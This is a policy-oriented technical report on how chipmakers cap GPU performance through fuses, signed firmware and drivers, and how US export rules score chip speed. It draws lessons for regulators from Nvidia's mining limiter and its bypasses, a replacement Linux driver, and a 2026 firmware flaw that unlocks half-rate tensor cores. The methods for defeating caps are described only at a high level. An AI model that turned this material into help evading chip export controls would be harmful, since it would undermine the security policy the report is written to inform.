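# Performance Caps on AI Chips: Whether Firmware or Software Can Undo Them, and How Regulators Could Check

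## How chips are slowed down at manufacture, and what a regulator needs to know

A performance cap is a limit, set by a chip's maker, that holds the chip below the speed, memory or bandwidth its silicon could deliver. The performance that the cap keeps from the buyer is called hidden capacity. Makers of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computing for artificial intelligence, sell many capped products. Some caps keep a cheap model from competing with an expensive one. Others bring a chip under a limit in export law, so that its maker can sell it in a country to which it may not export the full-speed version.

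Whether a buyer can undo a performance cap depends on where in the chip the maker put it and what protects it there. These manufacturing details therefore matter to governments that base export rules on chip performance.

### One die, several products

A die is the single piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits. Designing a new die is expensive and takes years, so makers design few of them and sell each design as several products. Defects are another reason to do this. A GPU consists largely of one block repeated many times. Nvidia calls its version the streaming multiprocessor (SM), and each SM in a recent Nvidia AI chip includes tensor cores, which do the matrix multiplications that AI workloads depend on. Manufacturing leaves random flaws in the silicon, and a flaw inside one block usually spoils only that block. The maker tests each die, switches off the bad blocks and sells the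 die as a working chip with fewer active blocks.

Suppose a die has 100 blocks, each with an independent 1 percent chance of a defect. About 37 percent of dies (0.99¹⁰⁰) will have no defects. If the maker promises only 96 working blocks, it can sell any die with four or fewer defects, which is more than 99 percent of them. Buyers expect identical products, so the maker enables exactly 96 blocks on every chip it sells. On more than a third of these chips, all four disabled blocks work. A buyer can't tell from the datasheet which disabled blocks are defective.

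Makers also disable working parts for commercial reasons. If demand for the cheaper model exceeds the supply of flawed dies, the maker slows down good dies. It can also remove a feature that data centres need and gamers hardly notice, then charge data centres for a version that has it.

Export rules give chipmakers another reason to slow chips down. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department body that writes and enforces export controls, bases its limits on chip performance. If a finished die exceeds a limit, its maker can slow it down and sell it much sooner than it could sell a new design. This is more worrying for a regulator than a chip slowed because of defects, since the disabled parts probably work.

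### Where a cap can sit

The most durable way to limit a chip's performance is to leave hardware out. A smaller die with half as many SMs, or a package with fewer stacks of memory, has nothing to unlock, so getting more performance requires building a different chip. Strictly speaking, this is not a cap, since the chip already delivers all it can.

A fuse is an element on the die that the maker can write once and nobody can reset. After testing a die, the maker writes fuses that record which units the chip may use. Fuses also hold secrets. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Nvidia's H100, the maker burns a unique identity key into fuses during manufacture, and only one of the chip's internal security processors can read it. How well a fuse enforces a cap depends on how the chip uses the fuse's value. If a wire carries the value straight to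 the unit it disables, software cannot intercept it. If a program reads the value and configures the unit to match, the value is still permanent, but the cap is only as strong as the protection around that program.

That program would be firmware, the low-level software that runs on the chip's own small processors. Firmware sets clock speeds, manages power and configures memory and links, so a maker can slow a chip by having the firmware write a lower value. Makers sign firmware to stop owners from replacing it with their own. The maker computes a signature from the firmware and a private key, and the chip checks it with the matching public key. Changing a single bit of the firmware makes the check fail. In this report, "signed firmware" means firmware that the chip runs only if it carries the maker's valid signature.

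Signatures work together with privilege levels. *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)* in the Linux kernel documentation, which covers Nvidia GPUs up to the Ampere generation of 2020, describes three levels. Code at the highest level can access nearly everything on the chip, and the hardware verifies that code's signature. This code also does some protected set-up work that the host computer's main processor cannot do, so an owner with full control of the host still cannot access certain settings.

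Some chip settings are stored separately from the firmware. *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, in the Linux kernel documentation, describes a security processor that manages a list of such settings on Hopper (2022) and Blackwell (2024), the generations after Ampere in Nvidia's data-centre line. An authorised party can change these settings without a firmware update. Each has a current value and a stored value that takes effect at the next start. The examples given include memory error correction and the configuration of NVLink, Nvidia's connection between GPUs, but no export cap. A maker could store a cap in the same way, and its strength would then depend on who may change the stored value.

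A chip's maker can lift a firmware cap at any time by signing a new version of the firmware. This ability is partly a commercial convenience. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, notes that some chip firms already offer "operating licenses" that let them deactivate certain features remotely. A regulator who relies on a firmware cap therefore depends on the maker's conduct, and on the security of its signing key, for as long as the chip is in use.

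The driver, the software on the host computer that operates the chip, is the easiest place to add or remove a cap. An operating system can require a signed driver, but the machine's owner chooses and configures the operating system. If only the driver slows the chip, a modified driver can run it at full speed.

The layer at which a protection works can also change from one generation of chips to the next. Zhu, Kim and colleagues (2017) found in *Understanding The Security of Discrete GPUs* that a feature software could not bypass in one version of a GPU could become a bypassable software feature in another. The GPUs they tested are long obsolete, but the finding is a good reason not to assume that a cap that held on one model holds on its successor.

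### How a GPU starts

The guarded settings depend on a chain of trust, a sequence of checks that runs each time the chip starts. Each stage checks the next before handing over control. On Hopper and Blackwell chips, the sequence is roughly as follows.

1. Power reaches the chip, and circuits read the fuses and pass their values to the rest of the die. This happens before any software runs. It relies on the factory having written the right values, and on nobody disturbing the circuits as they read.

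2. The secure coprocessor, a small processor inside the chip that checks firmware and guards protected settings, starts from code in read-only memory. Nvidia calls it the Foundation Security Processor. It runs independently of the host computer and has finished its own secure start by the time the driver loads. Nothing checks the read-only code, so this stage relies on that code being correct. The maker cannot rewrite it in chips it has already sold.

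3. The driver tells the coprocessor where in the host's memory to find the next piece of firmware, and supplies a cryptographic fingerprint, a public key and a signature. The coprocessor checks these and starts the firmware, which in turn checks and loads the main control program. The stage relies on the secrecy of Nvidia's private key. It also needs some fixed reference inside the chip, typically in read-only memory or fuses, that ties the public key to Nvidia; otherwise anyone could send a home-made key along with home-made firmware.

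4. The verified firmware writes the protected settings and takes charge of the chip's resources. Here everything relies on the firmware having no flaw through which less privileged software could write those settings too.

5. The driver takes over day-to-day operation by sending requests to the control program. The earlier stages do not rely on the driver's honesty. In stage 3 it acts only as a courier, and if it alters what it carries, the signature check fails.

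A cap applied in stage 1 or 4 is in place before the driver can make any requests. If a cap exists only in stage 5, no earlier check backs it up.

Nvidia's own paper, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), adds that hardware prevents anyone from modifying the firmware between loading and the next reset. Without that lock, a check at loading time would offer little protection. Ampere chips reached a similar state, but the driver had to manage several stages and internal processors to get there. *FWSEC (Firmware Security)*, in the Linux kernel documentation, describes a verification step on those chips too, which runs after every reset and before other processors on the chip receive their code.

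Outsiders know the overall structure of this chain better than its details. Gu and colleagues, at IBM Research and Ohio State University, had to reconstruct it from patents, open-source drivers, intercepted messages and an Nvidia engineer's post on a developer forum. They could not see how one internal processor hands over to another. They also found signs in the driver that Blackwell moves part of the start-up work to a different security processor, the kind of change between generations that Zhu and colleagues had warned about.

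The same team scanned every location in an H100's control area that is visible from the host computer, about 4.2 million in all. In normal operation, roughly 8 percent returned a value and 80 percent returned an error. After the team switched on the chip's confidential computing mode, which hides a customer's data from whoever runs the server, only 1,042 locations still returned anything other than zero or an error. No public documentation covers all of those locations, so Gu and colleagues asked Nvidia what they do. A regulator in the same position could not list every setting that affects a chip's speed without the maker's help.

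### Old firmware and physical access

A valid signature shows who issued a piece of firmware, but not whether it is still safe to run. Suppose version 5 contains a flaw that lets a user change a guarded setting, and version 6 fixes it. Version 5 still has a valid signature, so an owner could reinstall it and exploit the flaw. Rollback protection prevents this by making the chip reject firmware older than a set version. A common method is to record the lowest acceptable version in fuses, so that the number can rise but never fall.

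An owner can undo a cap that arrives in an update by reinstalling the previous version, unless the chip has rollback protection. Even with that protection, the owner can decline the update if nothing else forces the change.

Nvidia has strengthened this layer over several chip generations. According to its developer site, firmware authentication began with the Volta generation. Over the Turing and Ampere generations, Nvidia added encrypted firmware, the ability to revoke old firmware, and countermeasures against fault injection, in which an attacker physically disturbs a running chip, for example through its supply voltage, to make a security check fail. Nertney and Mandakolathur list software rollback among the threats that the confidential computing mode of Hopper and Blackwell addresses, but they do not explain how the mode addresses it.

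They also put "sophisticated physical attacks" outside its scope, which makes it a poor fit for export caps. Confidential computing protects a customer's data from the operator of a data centre, whereas a cap has to hold against the chip's owner, who may keep the chip on a bench for years. Gu and colleagues also exclude attacks that open the package, partly because such attacks are likely to destroy the chip. That risk strongly deters someone who wants the data on one particular GPU, but it is a much weaker deterrent to an attacker who owns thousands of identical chips and can ruin a few while looking for a method that works on the others. CNAS says more generally that commercial hardware protections do not usually aim to stop a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

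### Rate, quota, memory and interconnect

Most caps limit how many operations a chip can perform per second, while a quota limits its total use. A chip at half speed does as much work in two years as a full-speed chip does in one, and two half-speed chips match one full-speed chip on any job that divides neatly between them. A rate cap therefore makes computing slower and more expensive but doesn't limit the total amount a buyer can do.

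CNAS describes a quota called "offline licensing". The chip needs an active licence, uses the licence up as it performs operations, and slows down or switches off once the licensed work is complete. This requires more of the hardware than a rate cap does, because the chip must keep a count that survives a loss of power and that its owner cannot wind back.

A cap can also apply to different parts of the chip, and the choice of part decides which work suffers. BIS treats them as separate quantities. In its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which opened a route for licensed sales of some AI chips to China, exporters must state the chip's computing score and four further figures:

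- total DRAM bandwidth, the rate at which the chip exchanges data with its memory chips;
- interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips, added up over all inputs and outputs in both directions but leaving out chips in the same package;
- copackaged DRAM capacity, the amount of memory inside the package;
- peak power consumption when the chip computes at its maximum score.

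Exporters must also explain any change to a model's specifications since its launch or earlier shipments. This matters for caps because chips sold under the same product name can have different limits.

A regulator needs to know a chip's memory bandwidth as well as its computing speed, because either can limit performance. The Nvidia H200 performs 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second and reads memory at 4.8 trillion bytes per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China*. That is about 206 operations for each byte, and work that needs fewer is limited by memory bandwidth. When a language model writes text for a single user, the chip reads each 16-bit parameter (two bytes) and uses it for one multiplication and one addition, which is about one operation per byte. Halving the chip's computing speed would hardly slow this job,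 but halving its memory bandwidth would make it take roughly twice as long. Training and serving many users at once reuse each parameter many times after reading it, so a cap on computing speed does slow them.

An interconnect cap barely affects a chip working alone, but it slows training when thousands of chips work on one model and must keep exchanging results. The "bandwidth bottlenecking" that CNAS discusses would use this effect to limit the size of a useful training cluster, by allowing fast communication only among a certain number of chips.

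### How US rules score computing speed

For computing speed, US export rules use a score called total processing performance (TPP). BIS set out the current formula in 2023, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. A multiply-accumulate is the calculation D = A × B + C, which chips repeat to multiply matrices. The factor of 2 in the score is there because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. The bit length is that of the largest input to the multiplication, and the score is the total across all processing units on the chip.

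Datasheets usually give speed in TFLOPS, trillions of floating-point operations per second, and that figure already includes the factor of 2. So the calculation reduces to the datasheet figure times the bit length. The H200's 989.5 TFLOPS at 16 bits correspond to 494.75 trillion multiply-accumulates per second:

2 × 494.75 × 16 = 989.5 × 16 = 15,832

AMD's MI325X, at 1,300 TFLOPS, comes to 1,300 × 16 = 20,800. Both are below the 2026 rule's threshold of 21,000.

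Multiplying by bit length keeps a maker from lowering the score by quoting a different number format. Many chips do twice as many operations per second when the numbers are half as long, so their score stays the same. For example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both score 4,800. If a chip's score varies by format, the highest one counts. The rules also exclude the higher speeds that makers advertise using sparsity, a technique that skips zeros in a matrix.

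TPP is a theoretical maximum that the rules base on the highest rate the manufacturer claims in its literature, not on a measurement. Real programs rarely reach this peak, so a test that records a speed below the limit shows that the chip can run at least that fast, but not that its true peak is below the limit.

The peak is the product of the number of enabled units, the operations each unit performs per clock cycle, and the number of clock cycles per second. Halving any one of these halves the TPP, and a maker can lower any of them. Fuses are well suited to limiting the number of enabled units. Firmware can limit the operations per cycle or the clock speed, and a driver can withhold work from units that could otherwise do it.

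Three hypothetical chips each score 7,916, half the H200's figure. The first has a smaller die with half as many SMs. The second has the full die with half its SMs fused off. The third has the full die with all its SMs working, but its driver holds it to half speed. A speed test run on the day of export with the maker's driver gives the same result for all three. After export, the first chip's score stays the same. The second's rises only if someone finds a way around the fuses, and the third's rises as soon as its owner installs a driver without the limit.

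A regulator therefore needs to know whether any capped chip now runs below the limit, and what it would take to make it exceed the limit. A speed test helps establish whether the chip is below the limit now. Judging how hard the cap would be to undo requires knowing where it sits, what protects it, and whether a method that works once has to be repeated by hand on every chip or can spread to all of them as a download.

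## Limits that relied on the driver: the GeForce mining limiter and blocked GPU-to-GPU transfers

In early 2021 gamers struggled to buy graphics cards, partly because miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying them in bulk. A miner's computer runs a fixed calculation, called a hash, on one trial number after another, and earns a reward when a result meets a target. Income therefore depends on the hash rate, the number of trials per second, usually given in millions (MH/s). GPUs do this work well. Smith and Cutress (2021), in *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware*, put the earnings of one RTX 3090, then the fastest of Nvidia's GeForce gaming cards, at about $15 a day.

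Nvidia responded by limiting how fast its new gaming card could mine Ethereum. The driver for the GeForce RTX 3060, released on 25 February 2021, detected specific attributes of the Ethereum algorithm and cut the hash rate by around 50 percent, according to Nvidia's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*. Games and other programs still ran at full speed. In the same announcement, Nvidia introduced a separate line of cards made only for mining.

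Nvidia first told the press that "the software cannot be hacked to remove the limiter", but soon narrowed the claim. PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'* gives the later version, that users could not remove the limiter from the driver because of a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware. Even if that was true, it covered only tampering with the driver. Miners could still reach full speed with a different driver that Nvidia had signed, or with mining software that the detector failed to recognise.

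Smith and Cutress doubted from the start that the cap would last. Because it worked in the driver, they wrote, miners needed to break only one driver to remove it from every RTX 3060. They gave a similar reason for Nvidia's decision not to cap its older cards, which was that miners could keep using the full-speed drivers already in circulation.

### Nvidia's own driver lifts the limit

Some of the first claims that miners had bypassed the limiter, in March 2021, were false. Tyson (2021), in *Nvidia GeForce 470.05 driver kills RTX 3060 hash rate limiter*, reported that those miners were mining a coin other than Ethereum. A real bypass followed on 15 March, less than three weeks after the RTX 3060 went on sale.

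The week before, Nvidia had given developers and members of Microsoft's Windows test programme a preview driver that lacked part of the limiter. Two German hardware sites, HardwareLuxx and ComputerBase, confirmed that this driver no longer slowed Ethereum mining (Smith, 2021, *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*). Nvidia admitted that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and withdrew it.

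The signature check worked as designed, and the card accepted the driver because Nvidia had signed it. The failure was in Nvidia's control over its own releases. Withdrawing the download did little good because the driver had no expiry date and people could keep sharing copies. Smith noted that every earlier driver for the RTX 3060 had included the limiter, so this release gave miners uncapped performance they could not otherwise have had. He estimated that an uncapped card could make around $5 a day in profit.

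The damage was limited because the driver was for Windows, while industrial miners mostly used Linux, and because some secondary checks still worked. One tested the width of the card's connection to the computer, since miners often attach many cards to one machine through narrow links that gamers wouldn't use.

To fix the limiter, Nvidia announced on 29 April that RTX 3060 cards shipping from mid-May would not work with any driver older than a new version with an updated limiter. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*, guessed that a fuse sets the oldest firmware the card will run, that firmware sets the oldest driver it works with, and the driver applies the limit. This would be a form of rollback protection. The change did not affect cards Nvidia had already sold, and Nvidia did not label the new cards differently. A buyer or inspector could therefore have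 two RTX 3060 cards with the same name and specifications, only one of which would run the faulty driver.

Nvidia then extended the limiter to more powerful cards. In *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*, Wuebbling announced that newly made RTX 3080, RTX 3070 and RTX 3060 Ti cards would ship from late May 2021 with a reduced hash rate and a "Lite Hash Rate" (LHR) label. Their firmware required a minimum driver version, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080*.

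### From partial recovery to full speed

Once new cards no longer accepted the faulty driver, developers of mining software targeted the limiter itself. On 15 August 2021, a new version of the mining program NBMiner raised the Ethereum hash rate of LHR cards from 50 percent of full speed to between 68 and 70 percent, according to TechPowerUp's *NBMiner Update Restores up to 70% Mining Performance of NVIDIA LHR GPUs* (2021). Liu, in *NBMiner Partially Cracks Nvidia Anti-Mining Limiter, Restores 70% Performance*, reported up to 41 MH/s for an RTX 3060 Ti, compared with roughly 60 MH/s without the limiter and 30 MH/s with it. The program ran with Nvidia's latest drivers, so nobody had needed to replace or modify a driver, and the weakness this time was in how the limiter handled the workload.

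Other mining programs left the Ethereum limit in place and used the remaining capacity to mine a second cryptocurrency at the same time. This was possible because the limiter slowed only the Ethereum calculation and did not reduce the hardware's capacity.

In late February 2022 a criminal group called Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen more than a terabyte of data from Nvidia's network, including schematics, employee credentials and source code for drivers and firmware. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Hackers who stole data from Nvidia demand the chipmaker remove cryptomining limitations* (2022) says the group wanted Nvidia to remove the LHR limiter as ransom. Forkast reported that the group later demanded that Nvidia make all its GPU drivers open source, and set a Friday deadline.

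The group did steal at least some data. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Hacked* reports that it released a file with password hashes (scrambled passwords) of all Nvidia employees. The group's claim to have a working tool against the limiter is much less certain. Digital Trends reported that the group was asking $1 million for the tool, but left open whether it existed. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Hackers Threaten to Release Mining-Limiter Killer* noted that the group had little reason to ask Nvidia to unlock the cards if it could already do so itself.

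An attacker can learn from stolen source code what a limiter detects and where its flaws are, but cannot use the code to sign altered firmware. A stolen signing key would be far more serious, because its holder could sign firmware with the cap removed and every chip that trusts the key would accept it. The maker could put a new key in future chips. For chips already sold, it would need a way to revoke the old key and a way to get owners to install the update that revokes it.

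On 7 May 2022 the mining company NiceHash announced that its software could fully unlock most LHR cards, as The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022) reported the next day. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry* describes a test in which an RTX 3080 Ti went from 77 MH/s to between 108 and 110. The starting rate was about 70 percent of the final one, not 50 percent, so it probably already included the effect of a partial workaround. The software also tuned the card's settings, which may account for some of the gain. TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* mentions a second independent check, by the Polish site Benchmark.pl. Tom's Hardware credited NiceHash with the unlock and did not connect it to the stolen data.

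Two cards with a newer version of the limiter, the RTX 3050 and the 12-gigabyte RTX 3080, remained limited at first. Tom's Hardware confirmed that the 12-gigabyte card still ran at around 65 MH/s. Twelve days after the first announcement, NiceHash released software that recovered 90 percent of full speed on both cards, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs* (2022).

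Nvidia responded with a new driver that restored the limit. It cut an RTX 3060 from 46 to 25 MH/s, Guru3D reported, but miners could avoid this by keeping the previous driver. The minimum driver version set in the cards' firmware did not block the previous driver, which was newer than that minimum.

Nvidia removed the limiter itself in October 2022, after Ethereum had switched to a system that needs no mining. The change came in a routine driver update whose release notes didn't mention it, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022). PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* confirmed the change on an RTX 3080 Ti, using a coin with nearly the same algorithm Ethereum had used. The card's mining speed rose from 75 MH/s with the old driver to more than 103 MH/s with the new one, a gain of over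 a third.

On most LHR cards, the limiter reduced the Ethereum hash rate by at least 30 percent for almost a year, while mining was most profitable, and that may have been all Nvidia wanted. But an export cap has to last as long as the chip is useful, even after the maker has lost interest in enforcing it.

### Why recognising a workload is harder than slowing an operation

The limiter had to identify when to slow the card and prevent owners from disabling the slowdown. In the comments under Smith and Cutress's article, Billy Tallis argued that the first task was the difficult one. A reader had cited Intel, which prevents owners from raising the clock speed of many of its processors. Tallis replied that hardware can measure clock speed directly, but that identifying a program's purpose is a different kind of problem, and that Nvidia was in effect putting an antivirus engine into its drivers.

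If a maker halves the rate at which a chip performs one type of multiplication, every program that uses that operation slows down, and rewriting a program helps only if the new version can avoid it. A workload detector instead relies on outward signs, such as the pattern in which a program reads memory. The chip's owner can keep altering the program until those signs disappear while the useful result stays the same. The hardware cannot provide a second barrier, because it must still run all permitted workloads at full speed.

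The maker also has to choose between more false alarms and more missed mining. A detector that reacts to weak signs will slow games or scientific programs that resemble mining, and customers will complain. One that reacts only to strong signs is easier to evade, because miners have less to disguise.

Another commenter on the same article, Butterfish, thought Ethereum was unusually easy to target because its algorithm reads memory in a distinctive way. Miners also could not change the algorithm freely, since doing so would split the currency in two. That may help explain why the limiter stayed partly effective for so long. But Tom's Hardware's *Despite Nvidia's Anti-Mining Lock, RTX 3060 Can Still Earn Up To $7 a Day Mining* warned before the card went on sale that even a slight change to Ethereum's protocol could make the limiter useless, and that other coins remained profitable.

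AI training would be harder for a cap to single out than Ethereum mining was for Nvidia's limiter, because training consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which also appear in scientific simulation and in running finished models. An AI developer can also rearrange its code without anyone else's agreement, so it could respond to a detector much faster than a cryptocurrency's community could.

Workload caps are also poorly suited to the way export rules measure chips. A general speed test of an RTX 3060 would not have revealed the limiter, because the card slowed down only when mining Ethereum. The limiter also did not change the card's total processing performance, which is a theoretical peak.

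### Direct transfers between GeForce cards

Nvidia's drivers also restrict how gaming cards communicate. Two gaming cards that share a job in one computer usually exchange results through the ordinary expansion slots, known as PCIe. One card can write straight into the other's memory, which engineers call peer-to-peer transfer, or the data can take a detour through the computer's main memory. The detour is slower. (Some chips made for export have limits on a faster kind of link between GPUs.)

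Owners of pairs of RTX 4090 cards, the top GeForce model of 2022, found that direct transfer between the cards did not work. One user reported failures on a forum for the AI software PyTorch, in the thread *DDP training on RTX 4090 (ADA, cu118)*. He or she had not seen them with two RTX 3090 cards, and noted that Nvidia had reproduced the problem. Later drivers reported direct transfer as disabled. One user wrote on Nvidia's own forum, in *Standard nVidia CUDA tests fail with dual RTX 4090 Linux box*, that he had switched to a modified driver that restored it. Another, in *P2P issue using two RTX 5090 GPUs*, described the same fix and assumed that the block also covered the next generation.

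These accounts come from users, not laboratory tests, but in all of them changing the driver restored the function, so the silicon must be capable of it. Only the driver enforced this cap, and the owner was free to replace it.

Enabling direct transfer between cards can bring only a small gain. In *Dual RTX 5090 TP=2*, a user ran a language model of 27 billion parameters across two RTX 5090 cards and measured an average improvement of about 2.7 percent. This is one person's test of one configuration. Training might benefit more, because it usually exchanges more data between cards than running a model does.

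In late 2026, Eric Hartford, founder of QuixiAI, made broader claims about Nvidia's driver. His project, nvdriver, replaces the part of Nvidia's Linux driver that runs in the core of the operating system. Its first release was on 29 November, according to CNews' *Новую видеокарту покупать не нужно. Написан драйвер, отключающий все ограничения Nvidia* (2026). Hartford and his collaborators used AI tools to work out how the original driver behaves. In Cybernews' *Developer reverse-engineers Nvidia driver, unlocks more performance by removing artificial software locks*, he describes what they found as a "deliberate, centralized software-locking system" that restricts cards according to the market they are sold in. The developers say their driver allows direct transfers between GeForce cards and lifts Nvidia's limit on how many videos a card can encode at once, along with some restrictions on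 sharing a card among virtual machines.

They also tested a server with eight Tesla V100 chips, a data-centre model from 2017, and measured memory bandwidth of 1,041.72 gigabytes per second per chip with the new driver, against 821.85 with Nvidia's. Gerke, in *Mehr Leistung und weniger Einschränkungen*, traced this 26.8 percent gain mainly to the memory clock, which the new driver raised by 26.2 percent, from 877.5 to 1,107 MHz. At equal clock speeds the two drivers performed about the same.

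Whether the V100's extra bandwidth counts as hidden capacity is debatable. Nvidia later sold the V100S, a version of the chip with its memory at the higher speed, which suggests that at least some V100s could always have run that fast. But the developers stopped applying the higher clock by default after occasional stability problems, so Nvidia may have chosen the lower speed partly to ensure that every chip ran reliably.

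Linuxiac's *Unofficial NVIDIA Linux Kernel Driver Emerges with CUDA Support* notes that nobody has independently verified the performance claims. The developers want to support nearly every Nvidia generation since 2014, but they have reported tests on only four models, according to *Для видеокарт GeForce появился альтернативный драйвер, разработанный энтузиастами* (2026) from the Russian technology site iXBT: the V100, the RTX 3090, the RTX 4060 and a laptop version of the RTX 3050 Ti. Gerke adds that users have reported success with an RTX 4090 and crashes with other cards.

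Regulators could use the project's method to test chips before export. A laboratory would replace the maker's driver with another and compare the results. If the chip runs faster or gains a function, nothing stronger than the driver was limiting that performance. The test would not show whether limits deeper in the chip can be removed. According to Tom's Hardware's *New open-source Linux Nvidia GPU driver unlocks hidden performance and features*, nvdriver still needs firmware from Nvidia's software package, so replacing the driver leaves any limit in that firmware in place.

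## A limit held in signed firmware: the half-speed tensor rate on GeForce cards

Nvidia limits a common type of matrix multiplication in the tensor cores of GeForce cards to half speed, and keeps the setting where the driver cannot change it. The limit applies to every program that uses the operation, so unlike the mining limiter, it has no detector for a program to evade.

The limit concerns how the chip adds up its results. The tensor cores' basic calculation is D = A × B + C, where C is the running total. In AI work, A and B usually contain 16-bit numbers in either FP16 or BF16 format. BF16 covers a wider range of values with fewer digits. The chip can keep the running total in 16 or 32 bits.

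A 16-bit total quickly loses accuracy. In FP16, 2,048 + 1 comes out as 2,048, because the format cannot represent odd numbers above that point. A chip that added up ones in this format, one at a time, would never get past 2,048. Sums in AI models often have thousands of terms, so developers usually choose 32-bit totals. The developer of one of the unlocks, whom Lowyat.NET quotes in *Modder Unlocks AI Tensor Core Limits On Older NVIDIA RTX*, says that "nearly all AI training and unquantized inference" works this way. (Unquantized inference means running a finished model without shortening its numbers to save memory.)

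On GeForce cards of the RTX 20, 30 and 40 series, multiplication with 32-bit totals runs at half the speed of multiplication with 16-bit totals. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 20, 30, and 40-series GPUs hacked* notes that Nvidia's professional Turing and Ampere cards, the counterparts of the RTX 20 and 30 series, do not have this limit. Nvidia builds both product lines from the same die designs, so the GeForce cards have hidden capacity to run at full speed.

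An RTX 2080 Ti ran almost exactly half as many tensor operations per clock cycle with 32-bit totals as with 16-bit totals. One streaming multiprocessor performed 511.7 operations per cycle with 32-bit totals and 1,022.1 with 16-bit totals, according to Comptoir Hardware's *Des moddeurs lèvent une limitation des Tensor Cores sur les GeForce RTX* (2026). Because these are counts per cycle, differences in clock speed can't explain the gap.

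Tom's Hardware found the half rate in Nvidia's published specifications, so Infobae went too far in reporting that Nvidia had never publicly acknowledged the limit. Nvidia has not explained why the limit exists. Comptoir Hardware attributes it to product segmentation, which is plausible given how much more the professional cards cost.

### A flaw in code that Nvidia had signed

In October 2026, independent developers released software that removes the limit from many of these cards. It relies on a flaw in Nvidia's signed firmware that lets outsiders change a protected setting. Jon Pry found the flaw on the CMP 170HX, a card Nvidia made for cryptocurrency mining, and described it in a June 2026 paper, *A Canary in the Crypto Mine*. Developers then adapted the method to GeForce cards.

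The chip checks a program's signature when it loads the program. If the program then handles some input wrongly, an attacker can supply input that makes it do something Nvidia never intended. Nobody therefore needed to steal Nvidia's signing key or alter its firmware. The program is still the one Nvidia signed, so it would pass another signature check.

Such a mistake is most serious at the highest privilege level, because an attacker who takes control of a program there gains access to nearly every setting on the chip. Each program the maker signs for this level is another place where one error could expose all the settings the level protects. A regulator assessing a firmware cap would need to know how much code runs at that level and who has reviewed it, as well as whether the chip checks signatures.

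The half-speed limit on the RTX 20 series, which went on sale in 2018, held for about eight years, much longer than the limits that depended on the driver. Miners could bypass the RTX 3060's limiter in less than three weeks. But this comparison probably makes signed firmware look stronger than it is. Mining paid cash every day, so people had an immediate reason to attack the limiter. Far fewer owners had a use for faster matrix multiplication until people began running AI models at home. Infobae links the interest in the unlocks to the recent shortage of AI chips and their rising prices.

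The method spread quickly. The developer of the RTX 30 version said on the forum Hacker News that the underlying exploits were other people's ideas, and others adapted that version to the RTX 20 and RTX 40 series. Tom's Hardware's *Open-source USB tool unlocks Nvidia's half-speed GPU AI limiter on Windows* describes a later release that made the unlock much easier for Windows users. Owners of other supported cards can apply the unlock by downloading it, without the specialist skill needed to find the flaw.

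The unlock disappears when the card loses power, leaving no permanent change to the firmware, so the owner has to apply it again at the next start. This is a nuisance on a home computer, but staff in a data centre could automate it. An inspector who found the data centre's cards switched off would see no sign of the unlock in their speed settings.

### How much speed the owners gained

The unlock doubles the peak rate of the capped operation, but most programs gain less. The table gives results that Tom's Hardware and Comptoir Hardware collected. All the matrix tests kept totals in 32-bit format. TF32 is Nvidia's shortened version of that format.

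| Card and test | Before (TFLOPS) | After (TFLOPS) | Change | Who measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090, peak rate, FP16 | 165.6 | 331.6 | +100% | Developer of the RTX 40 version, one card |
| RTX 4090, matrix benchmark, FP16 | not given | not given | +12 to 34% | One independent owner |
| RTX 4090, matrix benchmark, FP16 | 118.4 | 171.5 | +45% | Another owner's report |
| RTX 4080, matrix benchmark, BF16 | 100.4 | 192.2 | +91% | One owner's report |
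| RTX 3090 Ti, matrix benchmark, BF16 | 87.5 | 157.4 | +80% | One user |
| RTX 3090 Ti, matrix benchmark, FP16 | 87.5 | 118.4 | +35% | The same user |
| RTX 3090 Ti, matrix benchmark, TF32 | 42.6 | 82.6 | +94% | The same user |
| RTX 2080 Ti, matrix benchmark, FP16 | 48.1 | 85.2 | +77% | A developer, one card |
| RTX 30 series, language model reading a prompt | – | – | +14 to 36% | User reports |
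| RTX 30 series, language model writing its answer | – | – | about none | User reports |

These results come from card owners, not laboratories. Most rows describe a single card, and the owners used different software and power settings, so the gains can't be compared between cards. Infobae says that TechPowerUp and ThePCEnthusiast verified the developers' measurements. Other outlets make no such claim, and Hardwareluxx's *GeForce RTX 20, 30 und 40* took its figures from the developers' project pages.

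Still, there is good evidence that the capacity exists. People with different cards from three generations found gains. On the RTX 2080 Ti, operations per clock cycle with 32-bit totals rose from 511.7 to 1,022.4, almost exactly the rate the card had always reached with 16-bit totals. A better cooler or a higher clock speed would not increase the number of operations per cycle.

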